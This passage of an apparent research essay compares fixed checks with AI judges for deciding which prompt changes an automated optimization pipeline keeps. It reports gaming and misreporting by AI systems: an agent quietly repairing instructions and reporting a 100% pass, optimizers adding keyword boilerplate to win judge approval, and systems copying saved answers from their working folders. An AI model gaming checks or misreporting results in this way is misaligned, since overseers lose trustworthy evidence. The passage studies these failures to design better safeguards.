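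*AEVAL* (2026) describes a case in which one agent held all these powers. The agent was testing a set of instructions when the run failed because a configuration entry was missing. It quietly repaired the instructions, reran them and reported a 100% pass, using checks it had written after seeing the corrected output.

In PROCTOR, the diagnoser, drafter and grader have no tools, so they can't search the files for answers. The orchestrator still has a lot of power, because it both measures the results and applies the changes. The fixed checks are only as reliable as the code that enforces them on the orchestrator.

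### The rule for keeping a change

Let $S$ be the current instructions and $p$ a proposed change. $M(p)$ is 1 if the change passes every fixed check on its text, and $T(p)$ is 1 if the grader approves it. The orchestrator applies the change only if both are 1:

$$M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1.$$

It then reruns the test cases. If $R$ is the share that the system passes, the change stays only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S),$$

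where $S \oplus p$ means the instructions with the change added.

The checks on the text normally allow at most two edits and one new example. They also search for directions for the system to open files or run commands, and confirm that the instructions still load and require the same output format. These checks take almost no compute, while testing takes a lot. In one run, diagnosing, drafting and grading used about 15,000 tokens, and testing used about 45 million.

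Suppose the drafter proposes the instruction "flag every clause that renews automatically". The change passes the checks on its text, and the grader approves it because the rule is clear and general. Before the change, the system passed 13 of 17 test cases. With the change, it passes three of the four cases it had failed, but wrongly flags lawful renewals in five it had passed. The total falls to 11, so the orchestrator undoes the change despite the grader's approval.

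The checks on the text would also overrule the grader, but they run first, so the grader never sees a change that fails them. We therefore can't tell from PROCTOR's records how many of those changes the grader would have approved.

The last comparison also sometimes depends on AI judges. A fixed rule compares the pass rates, but in the two sets of contract tests with free-form answers, an AI judge decides whether each answer passes.

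### The rubric that disappeared

Wahi decided to take the final say away from AI judges after a series of failures. In an early prototype, an AI judge rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote the judge's rubric to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring program silently entered a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system chose the broken version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

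Giving every program a score of 3 can match expert ratings more closely than the scores of an AI judge that has read the code. If experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.33. Scoring all three programs 3 gives an average error of 0.67.

The failure is an odd argument for putting fixed rules above AI judges, because fixed rules caused it. One rule filled in the missing ratings, and another picked the version with the lowest error. PROCTOR's output-format check should catch this now, but only because someone thought to add it.

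In another failure, an AI judge favored explanations that used certain terms, so the optimizer had the system begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no better at finding violations. This was reward hacking, even though no model was trained. Comparing pass rates wouldn't have stopped the change, because it raised the pass rate.

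Wrong labels can also distort the comparison. A program that processed human feedback had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from a system's instructions so that the system's answers would match those labels.

In a third incident, systems under test found saved answers in their working folders and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, but only 68.1% after Wahi removed the files. One badly written case revealed the copying because it required the system to report a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest reviewer would do. PROCTOR now deliberately includes impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating.

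### Six versions of a judge's rubric

Wahi also tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its instructions. The table shows the number of code directories, out of 54, for which the judge's scores exactly matched the reference labels.

| Round | Instructions | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
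| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for similar leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric had stopped helping and that constraining the order of the output worked better. The reported gain of 9.3 percentage points compares round 6 with round 5, the worst of the six rounds. The judge matched three more directories in round 6 than it did with the original rubric. Each figure comes from a single run, so that difference could easily be chance.

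The labels are also less reliable than they appear, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. The table therefore mostly measures how well one AI judge agrees with another, as Wahi acknowledges.

Better rubrics might still help, despite the four failed rewrites. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges write a rubric for each question before comparing answers. Two measures of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and 11.0%, although a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Giving reasons before the verdict doesn't always help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, models trained using judges that gave the verdict first were usually better.

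### Thirteen rejections in about fifty rounds

Over about 50 rounds, PROCTOR's fixed gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. The grader had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. One of the test sets has nine cases and a baseline of 88.9%, so this may have been a drop from eight passes to three.

These six cases are the best evidence in Wahi's report against giving the grader the final say. The grader has the proposed wording but no information about how the system will behave with it. To calculate an error rate, we would also need to know how many changes the grader approved.

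The other seven rejections are harder to interpret. Three changes contained instructions for the system to read files or run commands, and one rejection followed a pass on an impossible case. Two changes added too many examples, but the drafter may have been following PROCTOR's shared instructions, which allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The last entry is the deleted rubric, which the prototype had in fact accepted.

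Most of the test sets have fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi ran each test once. Rerunning unchanged instructions typically changed the result by at most one case. A one-case difference is enough to make the orchestrator undo a harmless change or keep a slightly harmful one.

The largest set had 100 cases, of which 81 guided the changes and 19 were held back. Pass rates rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases and 10.5 points on the 19. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to claim that the improvements generalize, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a difference of only two cases. The fixed checks also rejected nothing during that run, so they can't explain the gain.

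All of this comes from one author's field report on one family of models, running on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but it doesn't measure how much it helps to rank fixed checks above the AI judge. That would require a comparison with the same system when an AI judge makes the final decision.

### Experiments on who should have the final say

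In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) made a cleaner comparison by applying two rules to the same AI reviewer's responses. In one task, the reviewer checked a proposed choice among seven sets of public projects. The choice had to be the set with the greatest public benefit among those that stayed within a budget and served enough people from a protected group.

Under the first rule, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under the second, it did so only if the reviewer documented that the proposal broke a limit and the recommendation didn't, and a program confirmed this against the data.

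When the proposal was already the best choice, the first rule let Qwen3-8B replace it with a worse one 59% of the time and Mistral-Small-24B 41% of the time. The second rule prevented all these mistakes, but it also blocked every improvement when the proposal met the limits and a better choice existed. That lowered the share of best choices by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral.

Among proposals that meet the limits, the stricter rule therefore does better with Qwen only if the share that are already best exceeds

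$$\frac{51.0}{51.0 + 59.4} = 46\%.$$

For Mistral, the threshold is 68%. These are small models on artificial tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to PROCTOR, but the tradeoff should: requiring proof protects good work but also blocks improvements that nobody can prove mechanically.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, studied a decision closer to PROCTOR's, whether to keep a rewritten set of instructions. On factual questions, the final instructions scored 0.908 when a fixed check against the right answers decided, 0.875 when the decisions were random, and 0.825 when an AI judge decided. This judge had passed a test of telling right answers from wrong ones. It accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the helpful ones. On mathematics, the final instructions scored 0.238 when a judge that had failed the test decided, worse than the 0.350 from random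 decisions.

With only two or three runs per method, the smaller differences mean little. The fixed check also had access to the right answers, which the AI judges lacked, so its advantage may come from better information rather than from being a fixed rule.

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) compared ways to choose which of an agent's notes to itself are worth keeping. Choosing them through randomized experiments led to an average score of 48.3 across four settings, compared with 33.9 for an AI curator that judged the notes alone. Nearly all of that difference comes from one setting, and without it the averages are 37.4 and 35.9.

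*The Blind Curator* (2026) found that when a judge passes too many failures, an agent can no longer tell which of its skills to discard, and that beyond a certain point no amount of data fixes this.

### Judgments that fixed checks can't make

Suppose the drafter adds a rule that no contract's first term may exceed 24 months. The rule belongs in the instructions if company policy sets that limit. But if the drafter added it because three failed test cases had longer terms, it has memorized the test. The rule can be worded identically in both cases, so a check of the text alone can't distinguish them. PROCTOR leaves this judgment to the grader, which can make it only if it has access to the policy.

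Fixed checks can also reject correct answers that differ from the expected one. One of PROCTOR's tests compares the passage a system quotes with the passage an expert marked. It divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in either, and requires at least 0.5. If the expert marked 40 different words and the system quotes only the 15 that matter, the result is 0.375 and the system fails. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole that gave the user a better result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one particular code change can reject other valid solutions.

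Passing every test doesn't make work acceptable either. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some AI changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current ones may do better.

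A failed check is a sound reason to reject work only if the check tests a requirement that all acceptable work must meet. Work that passes may still have faults the check doesn't cover.

### A proposed judge with four roles

As future work, Wahi also proposes splitting the AI code judge into four roles. Wahi hasn't run this design on the 54 directories and makes no claims about its performance.

One program in Wahi's tests kept allocating memory in a busy loop without releasing it, and would eventually crash. The AI judge gave the program 4 out of 5 for robustness, and the human expert gave it 1. Under the proposal, an *examiner* would first list what the code does, including where it allocates and releases memory, without rating anything. An *advocate* would argue for the highest score the list supports, and a *challenger* would argue that the leak is a serious fault. The *adjudicator* would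 check the challenger's claim against the list, weigh both arguments, and write its reasons before its scores.

The challenger is an ordinary critic, but the adjudicator has less freedom than in most designs. Once the adjudicator confirms a critical leak, the robustness score can't exceed 2, which would bring it within a point of the expert's. The overall score can't exceed any category score of 3 or below, so it can't exceed 2 either. The same rules would cap a program's overall score at 2 for keeping all its code in one large file, however good the rest was.

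Two of the failed rubric rewrites already included instructions for the judge to limit scores for leaks. The limits may work only if ordinary code applies them after the adjudicator confirms the fault. The adjudicator also can't confirm a leak that the examiner didn't list.

The design needs four model calls instead of one, so a fair test would compare it with a vote among four single judges. The test should also include a single judge whose scores are limited by the same ordinary code, since those limits alone might produce the whole gain.
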